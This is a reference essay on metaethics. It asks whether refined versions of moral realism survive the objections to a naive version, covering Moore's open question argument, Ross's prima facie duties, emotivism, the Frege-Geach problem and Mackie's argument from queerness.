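# Naive and refined moral realism: do the refined views survive the objections to the simple one?

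## What moral realism claims, and what makes a version of it naive

Moral realism is the view that moral claims, such as "stealing is wrong", purport to state facts, and that some of these claims are true. It is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they call an act right or wrong and whether they can be correct. Realists disagree about which acts are wrong and about what sort of thing a moral fact is. Some think moral facts are the kind of facts the sciences study, some think they are a separate kind, and some think they are facts about God.

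The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005; text dated July 2026) compares the claim that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Both appear to report a fact, and to be true if things are as they report. Realists think this appearance is correct in both cases.

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about what a moral sentence does and what, if anything, makes it true. Realists need not be stricter about right and wrong. Sayre-McCord (1986) points out in *The Many Moral Realisms* that both sides can say that the Nazis were bad, and even that they were really bad. Anti-realists work hard to show that their theory lets them say whatever a decent person would say.

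### The disputed third claim

Most realists add that moral facts are stance-independent, meaning that they hold whatever any person or group believes, feels or wants about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that, but its value of $1000 depends on us, since it would be worth more if everybody thought it worth more. Most realists think that wrongness, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what we think.

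In a stricter wording that Preston Werner quotes, the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau says that no endorsement from an "actual or hypothetical perspective" makes the basic moral standards true. Slavery would have to be wrong even if everyone alive approved of it. Because of the word "hypothetical", its wrongness also couldn't consist in what some perfectly informed and impartial judge would say about it.

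Philosophers dispute whether the definition of realism should include independence from minds. Sayre-McCord leaves it out because he wants one definition that works for every subject, and the requirement fails for psychology, where the facts are about minds. He defines realism about any subject as two theses, that the claims in question are literally true or false and that some are literally true, and adds "Nothing more." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism raises a further worry about morality. Whether an act was wrong usually depends on what the agent intended and how much pain followed. Intentions and pains are mental, so a carelessly worded independence requirement would make moral anti-realism trivially true.

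That second worry seems answerable. A slave's pain is a state of mind and surely part of what makes slavery wrong, but it is not an opinion about slavery. Moral facts can therefore depend on pain and still be stance-independent, as long as they don't depend on anyone's approval of the act that causes it.

The more general complaint, that Sayre-McCord's two theses neglect other dimensions of the debate, is harder to dismiss. Finlay (2007) makes it in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, where he also finds no consensus on what "realism" should mean in ethics, and usage remains split. The anti-realism entry keeps objectivity in its definition, as the traditional choice, and mentions "minimal moral realism" as a name for the two theses alone.

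The choice of definition decides who counts as an opponent. Three rival views come up throughout the dispute.

- **Non-cognitivism.** Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes or commitments and do not state facts. For A. J. Ayer, who defended an early version, "Stealing money is wrong" does roughly the work of "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.
- **Error theory.** Error theorists agree with realists that moral sentences purport to state facts, but hold that none is true, because the facts they need do not exist. Their position resembles that of an atheist, who grants that "God loves you" makes a claim about the world and thinks the claim untrue.
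- **Constructivism.** Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true when a suitable standpoint would endorse it, for instance the standpoint of people choosing rules under fair conditions. They are realists if the two theses are enough, and anti-realists if realism also requires stance-independence.

### Three things people mean by "naive"

"Naive moral realism" has no settled definition. Writers use the phrase for at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

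The term often names an outlook that philosophers attribute to people who have never studied the question. The abstract of *Naive Moral Fictionalism* uses it this way, for an illusory belief that moral values are real and have an objective standing of their own. Greene (2002), in *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, describes someone with this belief more fully. You turn a corner, find some youngsters setting fire to a cat for fun, and think, "That's wrong!" Most people would deny that it is wrong because they dislike it. They would also deny that it is wrong because their community forbids it, since it would still be wrong if the community changed its mind. Greene thinks that anyone who denies both already holds an unspoken theory of morals, moral realism. He also thinks the theory is false, "a mistake we were born to make".

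Surveys can test whether ordinary people think like this, and Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, interprets several of them as showing that people are realists about some moral issues but not others.

Psychologists use "naive realism" in a broader sense. In *Delusions of objectivity*, Harford (2016) reports that the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross uses the term for the feeling that one sees the world as it truly is, without bias or error, so that anyone who sees it differently must be deluded. To illustrate how bias shapes perception, Harford cites a 1954 study in which Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Dartmouth and Princeton a recording of a football game between the two colleges. The feeling Ross describes is not specific to morals, since a person could have it about football and have no opinion on whether there are moral facts. But his description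 fits well with how a naive moral realist treats people who disagree.

Philosophers of perception use "naive realism" differently, as the name of a serious theory, and *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (Werner 2023) asks whether that theory could apply to morals. Suppose you look at a notebook on your desk. According to representationalists, your experience represents the notebook in roughly the way the sentence "There is a notebook on the desk" does. On this view, neither the sentence nor the experience contains the notebook itself. Naive realists hold instead that when you see the notebook as it is, the notebook is part of your experience, and that the experience makes you directly aware of it.

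Some philosophers think that we can perceive wrongness as well as shape and colour, though they almost always say that experience represents the wrongness. The naive version makes the stronger claim that when you see the youngsters and the cat, the wrongness of what the youngsters are doing is itself part of your experience. Werner is sympathetic to this view but does not treat it as obvious. He considers three reasons for believing it: it might explain why the sight moves people to act, how moral words get their reference, and how anyone knows that morality has authority over us. He thinks the argument about reference has no force, and that the other two have some force only for someone who already accepts other contested views about morality.

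People also use the phrase for a crude form of realism that they want to refute. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made fun of the idea that realists need special moral particles, which he called "morons", and Reisner has a section headed "No Morons" in an article on Dworkin's objections to the charge that moral facts would be too strange. Popular writers use "naive" even more loosely. In *Metaethics for Dummies*, the blogger edokwin mentions "naive or slapdash versions" of the view that moral facts are natural facts, with the writer Sam Harris in mind. Harris thinks that science can study wellbeing and that this settles what is good. He does not think that people simply see wrongness, so "naive" here means roughly "under-argued", a criticism that applies to a bad version of any theory.

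With a label like "naive", a critic can refute the crude view and claim to have refuted realism. *Naive Moral Fictionalism* makes a related complaint against moral fictionalists, who treat moral talk as resting on a mistaken belief in objective values. According to the abstract, fictionalists have not adequately defended their assumption that this belief is common.

### Six commitments

Since usage is this loose, a working definition has to be stipulated. The one below is this reference's own reconstruction, and no philosopher is on record as holding the whole of it. A naive moral realist accepts stance-independent moral facts and adds six commitments, with no account of what moral facts are or how anyone comes to know them:

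1. Moral qualities belong to acts as plainly as shape belongs to stones.
2. We detect these qualities directly, so how an act strikes us is how it is.
3. Whoever detects them is moved to act.
4. They give everyone categorical reasons, that is, reasons that apply to a person whatever that person wants.
5. Every moral question has one answer, the same everywhere.
6. Whoever disagrees is at fault.

Professional philosophers have written things close to the first commitment. Jonathan Dancy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism, says that "we take moral value to be part of the fabric of the world". David McNaughton, in a passage that appears in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, says that we meet moral value as something independent of our beliefs and feelings about it. Both are describing the view from which reflection starts, and both think we may keep it until someone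 gives us a good reason to abandon it. But McNaughton adds that discovering value may take careful thought or attention, which already departs somewhat from the second commitment.

Greene attributes the second commitment to nearly everyone. He writes that moral judgement feels like a perceptual ability that picks out moral facts immediately and reliably. His evidence does not fit this claim neatly. In an experiment he discusses, people heard about Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who decide to have sex, and then had to explain why this was wrong. Someone who simply sees wrongness ought to answer as he would if asked why he thinks a lemon is yellow, by telling the questioner to look at it. Most subjects instead looked for reasons, such as the risk of disease in the children, and many found that they could not give adequate ones.

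Greene concludes that people reached the verdict by intuition and came up with reasons afterwards because Western culture expects them to have reasons. He may be right about the order. But people don't look for reasons to call a lemon yellow, and their search for reasons here suggests that they don't take a moral verdict to be quite like a report of colour.

The third commitment is that detecting a moral quality moves a person to act accordingly. Werner says of the burning cat, an example that goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that a decent person's immediate reaction is to try to save it. The qualification "decent" matters because the youngsters who set the cat on fire see it too. A naive realist has to say that they fail to detect the wrongness, since the third commitment would be false if they detected it and carried on happily. This commitment is related to motivational internalism,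 the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby moved, at least somewhat, not to do it. But internalists tie the motive to the judgement, whether or not it is correct, while naive realists tie it to contact with the quality itself.

Werner explains categorical reasons by contrasting morality with table manners. According to etiquette, the salad fork goes outside the dinner fork, but you can ignore this rule if you do not care about etiquette and have no other reason to follow it. Not caring about morality does not excuse a person from following it and, if anything, makes the person worse. The fourth commitment differs from the third because a categorical reason to stop applies to the youngsters even if they feel no pull towards stopping.

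The fifth claim is stronger than the claim that there are moral truths, because it also excludes moral questions with no determinate answer and duties that vary from one society to the next. The comparison with stones makes this claim tempting, since a stone does not change shape when carried across a border.

The sixth commitment follows almost automatically from the second. If wrongness is plain to see, then there must be something wrong with a person who looks and does not see it. This closely matches what psychologists call naive realism. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist?* describes studies from 2014 in which Eran Halperin and Meytal Nasie tested whether learning about this bias could prepare Israelis and Palestinians for compromise. Some participants read a passage about people who take their own view for the only truth and attribute disagreement to ignorance, irrationality, ideological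 bias or self-interest. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves, and that naive realism is part of the cause. This research makes it easy to believe that real people hold the sixth commitment, though it does not bear on whether there are moral facts.

### How much of this a realist can give up

Of the commitments a realist can give up, the second is perhaps the easiest, because realism doesn't promise that anyone can find out what the moral facts are. The anti-realism entry points out that a person could believe that some moral judgements are objectively true and that nobody is ever justified in making one. It also notes a tension between mind-independent moral facts and moral knowledge, both of which realists tend to want, since we could all be mistaken about facts that don't depend on our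 minds. Sayre-McCord, in *Moral Realism*, allows that a realist may think the vast majority of mankind has misunderstood justice, or may have no confident view of what justice requires. Such a realist is in no position to blame everyone who disagrees, so a realist can drop the sixth commitment too.

The first no longer applies once a realist says what moral facts are. For example, some utilitarians identify moral obligation with the production of happiness. This is a form of moral naturalism, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) notes, usually means the version of realism on which moral facts are natural facts. For these utilitarians, the wrongness of a tariff is real, but nobody could see it by looking at the tariff. Someone would have to trace its effects on people over several years.

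A realist can also deny the third commitment and hold that some people see clearly that an act is wrong but do not care. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgement necessarily motivates people or only usually does.

The fourth claim is also separate from the others, as Finlay shows by dividing realism into four theses. The first and weakest is that moral claims have truth-values that do not depend on anyone's attitude to the claims. The second is that moral facts make some of these claims true, and the third is that these facts do not consist in anyone's attitudes, actual or possible. The fourth and strongest is that morality has authority over people regardless of their desires. One can accept the first three theses and reject the fourth. Someone who did so could say that a planter's slaveholding was wrong as a matter of fact, but that a planter with no relevant desire had no reason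 to stop.

As for the fifth, the anti-realism entry describes someone who thinks that different duties apply to different social castes and, when asked why, says that the universe is simply like that. This answer is repellent, but it is realist because it treats duties as independent of opinion, even though it denies that they are the same for everyone. Sayre-McCord adds that realism seems compatible with vague predicates, so some moral questions might have no definite answer while others do.

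A realist can reject all six at once. An objection that defeats naive realism may therefore fail against other versions, so each objection has to be checked against each version. But the refinements may have a drawback. According to Finlay, any theory in this area has to do justice to how morality appears to us, which pushes towards realism, and has to fit what we otherwise know about minds and the world, which pushes away from it. Giving up commitments makes the second requirement easier to meet and tends to make the first harder. A planter who acts wrongly and has no reason to stop is easier to fit into a scientific picture than one under a categorical demand, but many people will feel that wrongness without a reason to stop isn't what they meant by "wrong". Sayre-McCord concedes that an account of moral facts that one philosopher finds illuminating may strike another as having changed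 the subject.

### A test sentence

The sentence "It was wrong to hold slaves in 1800" can be used to compare versions of moral realism. The law of Virginia and of Jamaica permitted slavery then, and many respectable people in both places approved of it. If wrongness depended on local law or approval, the sentence would be hard to defend. Yet hardly anyone now doubts it, and few who accept it think they are only reporting a modern taste. An anti-realist can condemn slavery too. Greene, who denies that any act is wrong as a matter of fact, warns against taking this to mean that everything is permitted, and says that people remain free to care about others and to act on that. But he cannot say that the sentence is true in the way it seems to be. A realist can, but must then explain what makes it true.

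According to the naive realist, slavery in 1800 had the property of being wrong as plainly as the auction block had a shape. Anyone who watched a sale could see that slavery was wrong, and whoever saw this was moved to oppose it. Every planter had a reason to free his slaves, whatever he wanted and whatever he stood to lose. On this view, slavery was wrong in both Virginia and Jamaica, and those who denied it were blind or corrupt.

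Thomas Jefferson is an awkward case for this answer because he condemned slavery in print in the 1780s but held slaves until he died in 1826. The naive realist can say that Jefferson never saw the wrong, or that he saw it and it moved him too little. Planters who felt no qualms are awkward in another way, since they looked at slavery every day. If someone asks what sort of quality this wrongness was, or how looking at a slave sale could reveal it, the naive realist can only repeat that slavery was wrong and that anyone could see it.

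## 1903 to the 1960s: Moore's non-natural goodness and the reaction against it

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore described goodness much like a naive realist would: "good is good, and that is the end of the matter". Unlike the naive realist, he gave an argument for saying no more, in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. He concluded that goodness is a real property that cannot be defined and is not a natural property such as pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral naturalism, his rejection of naturalism shaped moral theory for nearly a century.

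### The open question argument

Moore wanted to know what property people attribute to a thing when they call it good. He was not asking which things are good, or how English speakers use the word "good", which he left to the writers of dictionaries. A hedonist might answer that "good" means "pleasant". Moore argued against this answer as follows.

1. If "good" means "pleasant", then to call a thing good is just to call it pleasant.
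2. In that case, someone who understands both words and knows that a thing is pleasant cannot sensibly go on to ask whether it is good. It would be like asking whether an unmarried man is a bachelor.
3. But people can sensibly ask this. A man who enjoys watching a dogfight may wonder whether his pleasure is good, and he is not wondering whether his pleasure is pleasant.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
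5. The question stays open whatever natural property a philosopher puts in the place of pleasure, so goodness is not a natural property at all.

Moore also tried the test on a cleverer definition, that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces this definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge society, in 1897. It separates what is good from what a person merely wants, since a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Moore replied that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and that we understand perfectly well what it means to doubt that it is.

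He wanted the argument to prove that goodness is simple, meaning that it has no parts. You can define a horse by listing its parts and how they fit together, but you cannot define yellow for someone who has never seen it. Physicists can say which vibrations of light go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. In the same way, all good things may share some further property, and Moore thought ethics should find out what it is. Philosophers who identified that property with goodness itself committed what he called the "naturalistic fallacy".

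A hedonist can accept this conclusion and still hold that pleasure is the only good thing, as long as he does not claim that this is true by definition. The argument also does not show that anything is good. Someone could accept all five steps and deny that anything has the property Moore was talking about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore largely took realism for granted.

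### Frankena's charge and the weak premises

William Frankena replied in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore had assumed what he needed to prove. A hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks the two words name one property. Moore accuses him of confusing two properties, but the accusation is correct only if there are two, which is the point in dispute. The hedonist can likewise say that the open question only seems open because people have not noticed that the two words mean the same.

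The charge of begging the question is fair to Moore's talk of a fallacy, since a person who offers a correct definition commits no fallacy. It seems less fair to the open question argument. A hedonist can check that the question makes sense to him without first agreeing that goodness is indefinable, and he then has to explain why it does. Pigden also denies that the argument begs the question. He thinks it is valid, and that the problem is with two premises it relies on.

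One premise is that if two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can tell by reflection that they do. This would rule out far too many definitions. A philosopher who defines knowledge or justice hopes to tell people something new, but people can sensibly doubt a definition that is new to them, and by Moore's test it is then false. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. The other premise is that words with different meanings always stand for different properties. Bob Durrant questioned it in 1970, and naturalists now commonly point out that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but name the same substance.

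Few philosophers still think that Moore refuted every kind of naturalism. But according to the abstract of *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy*, philosophers often defend his argument when it is used against the claim that moral words and natural words mean the same thing.

Moore had a second argument, which Pigden separates from the first. Suppose a hedonist urges people to pursue pleasure because it is good. If "good" means "pleasant", he has told them that pleasure is pleasant, which gives them no reason to do anything. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thinks Moore showed that some naturalists were inconsistent but did not disprove naturalism, and that seems right. Russell's definition escapes this second argument because he was using it to explain why people have a motive to pursue what they think good, not to recommend anything.

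### Self-evidence and prima facie duties

If goodness has no definition, nobody can work out what is good from the meaning of the word. Moore thought that the most basic claims about what is good do not follow from any other claims either, and he called them self-evident. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a later chapter of *Principia*, he warns that "self-evident" does not mean that they seem true to him or to everybody. We may believe a claim because it seems true, but that is never the reason it is true. In his *Preface to the Edition* he says that by calling such claims intuitions he means only that no one can prove them, and implies nothing about how we come to know them.

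In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross says that a self-evident claim needs no proof, but that people see its truth only once they are mature enough and have given it enough attention. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls do, and eventually sees by reflection that two and two must make four. Ross thinks we learn that promises bind us in the same way, beginning with particular promises. This comes close to saying that properly understanding a self-evident claim is enough to justify believing it. The claim need not be obvious to someone who has thought about it only briefly.

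The principles Ross considers self-evident are about what he calls prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it your duty outright if the act were not also of some other kind that matters morally. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at noon for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. You have a prima facie duty to keep your promise and another to relieve distress, but you cannot do both. Keeping the promise would be your duty outright if it did not also mean leaving injured people without help. Ross thinks you should stop and help.

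Ross apologises for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a duty that may turn out to be an illusion. On his view, if you break a promise to a friend because you stopped to help at an accident, your friend's claim on you is still real. You will feel some compunction about breaking your word, and you ought to make it up to your friend. Ross lists seven sources of such claims, without insisting that the list is complete: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others.

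Moore would have agreed that you should stop, but for a different reason. He thought that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Ross asks us to suppose that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, and the two acts are otherwise equal in value. On Moore's theory, you must break the promise. Ross thinks that on reflection we do not believe this, and that only a much larger difference in good would justify breaking it.

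A utilitarian can reply that every broken promise damages general trust, so the totals are never that close. Ross imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether he keeps the promise will not affect general trust, yet Ross thinks it absurd to suppose that this cancels the duty to keep it. The example seems to show that trust is not all that makes promises binding, although a utilitarian could accept that the dying man may break his word.

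Ross claims certainty only for the principles of prima facie duty. He has no general rule for weighing these duties against each other, and every act has effects on other people that nobody can foresee. So your judgement that you should stop at the accident is a considered opinion and, as he says, "it is never more". He sees much truth in describing the right act as a fortunate act.

### How naive were Moore and Ross?

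Moore and Ross are much less naive about moral knowledge than about moral facts. Moore flatly rejects the idea that things are as they seem to us. He also thinks we have to investigate an act's results to find out whether it is right, so nobody could see that an act is wrong just by watching it. Ross agrees that we cannot simply see what to do in a particular case.

Ross's realism is at its most naive about moral principles. He writes that the plain man's main moral convictions are "knowledge from the start", and he can only ask a reader who does not find that promises bind to reflect again. Elsewhere he treats the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as data, and says that we have to reject some of them when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection.

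Ross therefore need not think that everyone who disagrees with him is at fault, since two people can know the same principles and weigh them differently. But on his view, someone who denies a principle must be immature or inattentive. This is awkward in the case of slavery, which many thoughtful and well-educated Virginians approved of in 1800. Ross can say that their approval conflicted with other convictions they held, such as that it is wrong to injure people. That is plausible for Jefferson, but less so for a planter who sincerely thought that the principle did not cover slaves.

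Moore and Ross both keep the commitment to categorical reasons. Moore connects goodness with what ought to exist, and Ross says we owe things to other people "whatever the cost to ourselves may be". Ross also holds that the same principles would apply in any possible universe with moral agents. He assumes there is a fact about which act is right even when nobody can be sure of it, so he comes close to the naive view that every moral question has one answer.

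Ross holds that the moral order is as much a part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the structure of space and number. This makes wrongness as real as the shape of a stone, although we find it by thinking rather than looking. Moore mainly says what goodness is not, namely natural, complex or definable. Neither description explains why someone who recognised that an act was good or right should be moved to do it. The naive realist simply asserts that he would be. Moore's argument does not depend on that assertion, but it does not explain the connection between recognition and motivation either.

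### Ayer and Stevenson

A. J. Ayer in 1936 and C. L. Stevenson in 1937 agreed with Moore that "good" does not mean "pleasant" or name any other natural property, but they did not agree that it must therefore name a non-natural one. Moore had considered only three possibilities: that "good" stands for something complex, that it stands for something simple, and that it means nothing. Ayer and Stevenson proposed that the word has meaning without standing for any property, because people use it to express attitudes. Their view, emotivism, is an early form of non-cognitivism.

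Ayer, a logical positivist, held that a sentence makes no factual claim if no observation could verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* explains the worry by noting that we can point to a cat on a mat but not to goodness. Ayer concluded that "Stealing money is wrong" makes no factual claim. Someone who says it is voicing disapproval, as people do when they boo at a match. He is not reporting that he disapproves, since that would be a true or false claim about himself. Stevenson added that a moral speaker also implicitly urges the audience to feel what he thinks they ought to feel.

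The positivists' test of meaning has few defenders now, but emotivists do not need it. They have better support because they can explain two things that Moore could not, both of which Suikkanen sets out in *Naturalism in Metaethics* (2016). The first is why, as Moore observed, someone could know every natural fact about an act and the question whether it is good would still be open. If judging an act good consists in wanting to do it, the question stays open because no belief about an act settles whether you want to do it. Knowing that it is sunny, for example, does not move you to go outside unless you want to be in the sun. The second is why people are usually moved to do what they call good, which is to be expected if judging an act good consists in wanting to do it. Emotivists need only ordinary desires for both explanations, whereas Moore needs a property that no science studies.

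Moore had already argued, in 1912, that moral judgements cannot be about the speaker's feelings. If one man says that he disapproves of stealing and another says that he does not, both may be telling the truth, yet people who argue about stealing do disagree. According to the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Stevenson answered that this argument works only against the view that people report their feelings when they make moral judgements. If they express their feelings instead, they can disagree by having conflicting attitudes, as a couple do when they want to go to different restaurants. Moore briefly conceded the point.

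### The Frege-Geach problem

A more damaging objection came from Peter Geach, in articles of 1960 and 1965. He credited the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege, so it has both their names. Consider this inference:

1. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the two premises and rejects the conclusion has made a mistake in logic. The inference has the form "If P, then Q; P; so Q", which is valid only if P means the same both times. For example, "If Tom is at the bank, he is near some money" and "Tom is at the bank" do not imply that Tom is near some money if the second "bank" means a riverbank.

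Now suppose that Ayer is right. Someone who says "Lying is wrong" as a premise of its own expresses disapproval of lying, but someone who says the same words after "if" does not. A person who has no objection to lying, or has never made up his mind about it, could accept the conditional. If the words get their meaning from the disapproval they express, they do not mean the same in the two premises, and the inference fails just as the one about Tom does. Yet it is obviously a good inference. Realists can explain why, because they think that "lying is wrong" states the same thing in both premises, though the speaker asserts it in only one of them.

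Ayer's view has the same problem with many other uses of moral words. Someone who asks or wonders whether lying is wrong uses the word "wrong" without expressing disapproval of anything.

In the best-known reply, from 1984, Simon Blackburn says that the conditional expresses an attitude too, but one directed at other attitudes. Roughly, anyone who accepts it disapproves of people who condemn lying but do not condemn getting a brother to lie. If he condemns lying himself but does not mind getting his brother to lie, he is the sort of person he disapproves of. Blackburn thinks this kind of clash between attitudes can serve in place of a contradiction, so that non-cognitivists can keep the logic of moral talk without accepting moral facts.

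Crispin Wright objected in 1988 that a clash of attitudes is the wrong kind of clash to explain the inference. Someone who accepts both of Geach's premises and denies the conclusion has contradicted himself, whereas a man who despises hypocrites and is one himself has only a moral failing. The objection looks serious, and later writers have tried to find a better explanation. Some, such as Michael Ridge in 2006, have built hybrid theories that combine cognitivist and non-cognitivist elements. But a hybrid theorist who relies on beliefs to account for the inference has conceded a good part of what Geach was arguing for.

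No reply has settled the problem, but non-cognitivism has survived it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism, revised in July 2026, still treats non-cognitivism as one of the two main ways of rejecting realism. Non-cognitivists now call themselves expressivists, and some later ones are willing to call moral sentences true.

Geach's inference is good evidence that moral sentences state something, because people reason with them just as they reason with sentences about cats. But it is no evidence that any of them is true, because a valid argument can have a false premise. For example, "If Mars governs tempers, it governs quarrels; Mars governs tempers; so it governs quarrels" is valid, though Mars does not govern tempers. An error theorist can likewise accept that Geach's inference is valid and agree with the realist about what "lying is wrong" means, but deny that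 lying is wrong.

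## 1977 to 1985: Mackie's argument that moral facts would be too strange, and McDowell's reply

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who taught at Oxford, took this position, at least as most readers understand him, and he gave error theory its name. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he agreed with Moore and Ross that people who call an act wrong mean to report an objective fact, but he argued that there are no such facts.

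### The two steps of the error theory

Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, compares Mackie's argument with the case against phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed in. If phlogiston existed, every flammable body would contain some and release it on burning. No substance does this, so there is no phlogiston. On the usual interpretation, Mackie argues in the same way:

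1. If there were moral values, they would be objectively prescriptive. They would make demands on people whatever anyone thought or wanted.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral values.

The first step is about moral thought and the second is about the world. A realist can therefore resist either step, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism points out. He can deny that morality involves demands of this kind, or accept that it does but deny that they are too strange to exist.

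For the first step, Mackie has to show that objective authority is essential to wrongness, not just that people believe in objective demands. People once believed that whales were fish, but their mistake didn't mean that there were no whales. People also believed that witches had magical powers. Those powers are essential to being a witch, so since nobody has them, there were never any witches. Much of the later dispute is about whether objective authority is essential to wrongness in the same way.

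In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) argues that Mackie never drew the conclusion in the third line. Berker counts 46 places in Mackie's chapter where he denies that there are objective values and 14 where he denies that there are objective moral values, but finds none where he denies without qualification that there are moral values. In the second half of the book, Mackie even defends a theory of right and wrong. Gilbert Harman joked that this was almost like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether He is wise and loving. Berker explains this by saying that Mackie thought moral values exist but depend on what people care about. The textual evidence for this is strong. But later philosophers, including Richard Joyce and Jonas Olson, have defended the full error theory, and the case against objective values is the same on either reading.

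The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, suggested that it makes no difference whether objective values exist. He compared two worlds, one with objective values and one without, in which people go on caring about the same things. Mackie replies, in a passage reproduced in *J. L. Mackie*, that only the first world contains something that "backs up and validates" some of these concerns. In that world, an abolitionist has noticed something that a planter has missed. In the second, the two care about different things, and neither is mistaken.

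Crispin Wright, quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error theory and fictionalism*, raised a different worry. If we learn from philosophy that no moral claim is true and go on making such claims, we seem to be acting in bad faith. Among error theorists, fictionalists would keep moral talk but treat it somewhat like talk about characters in a novel, while abolitionists would largely give it up. Wright's objection makes error theory uncomfortable to live with, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false.

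### What Mackie found strange

Mackie called his best-known argument the "argument from queerness", using "queer" in its older sense of "odd". Objective values, he wrote, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". *The Argument from Queerness*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that Mackie objects that they would be odd in a way that has no counterpart in the scientific picture of the world. Oddness alone is no objection, since physicists believe in quarks and black holes, which are also odd.

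The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* separates several charges that Mackie ran together. Two are that moral facts would have to motivate whoever knew them and that they would have to give people reasons regardless of what those people wanted. Mackie also found it mysterious how moral facts could depend on natural facts without following from them, and how anyone could know moral facts without a special faculty. The entry notes that the charge about knowledge depends on the others, since we would need a strange faculty only if the facts were already strange.

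Mackie gave two illustrations of what objective values would be like. In Plato's theory, anyone who knows the Form of the Good is moved to pursue it. If you pass a man lying injured in the road and recognise that it would be good to help, you will feel drawn to help. Mackie says that goodness would then have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. In the theory of Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, a situation can itself require a certain action, so you would be required to help the man even if you felt nothing.

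These are different ideas, and they have caused some of the confusion about what Mackie objected to, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement. Berker reports that David Brink finds both ideas in Mackie, while Joyce and Richard Garner find only the one about reasons. Mackie gave their reading some support in 1982, when he wrote that calling objective prescriptions action-guiding means that they give reasons independent of the agent's desires. The naive realist still has to answer the charge about motives, because she thinks that whoever detects wrongness is moved by it.

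### Do moral facts have to move us?

According to Mackie's argument about motives, moral facts would exist independently of our attitudes and would move anyone who knew them. But nothing that exists independently of our attitudes moves everyone who knows about it. A driver who reads that the bridge ahead has collapsed, for example, stops only because he wants to go on living.

John McDowell published his own answer to Mackie in 1985. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he says that Mackie's target is the idea that a value would move anyone who recognised it, apart from cases such as weakness of will. On this reading, Mackie was not attacking what McDowell calls the "crazy idea" that values affect the desires of people who are blind to them, and nobody needs to defend that idea.

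In work published in 1986 and 1989, Brink answered that even someone who recognizes a moral fact need not be moved by it. He described an amoralist, a person who accepts that an act is wrong and does not care. A slave trader might say, "Of course it's wrong, but it pays well." If such a person is possible and means what he says, motivational internalism is false, and moral facts need no special power to motivate. Most people act on their moral beliefs because they want to do what is right, or at least care about others, and the trader lacks these desires.

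Internalists often reply that the trader doesn't think his trade is wrong and means only that other people call it wrong. That may be true of some cynics, but the trader might reason about morality as well as anyone, condemn other people's crimes and admit that his neighbours would be wrong if they approved of his trade. Internalists who still deny that he thinks his trade is wrong seem to be protecting their theory.

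A different answer is that some natural facts do move whoever is aware of them. If your hand is on a hot stove, you feel pain and want it to stop, and nobody thinks that pain is too strange to exist. This is a fair reply to the claim that no natural fact is a source of motives. But pain is a state of mind that moves the person who feels it. A buyer at a slave auction could know that the people on the block were in agony and be unmoved. Some patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia even report that a pinprick hurts but do not mind it.

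The comparison with pain suggests looking for the source of the motive in the person's mind, and *The Argument from Queerness* argues for doing so. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she ought to report her employer for fraud, and is moved to report him. If the employer were innocent but everything looked the same to her, she would believe the same and be moved in the same way. So her belief explains her motive whether or not it is true. This is a serious problem for the naive realist's third commitment, which ties the motive to contact with a real moral quality.

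Placing the motive in the mind creates a new difficulty. Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that only desires motivate. If they are right, and moral judgements motivate by themselves, then those judgements look more like desires than beliefs, as Ayer thought, and desires are not true or false. A realist has to reject Hume's view, as McDowell does, or deny that moral judgements motivate by themselves.

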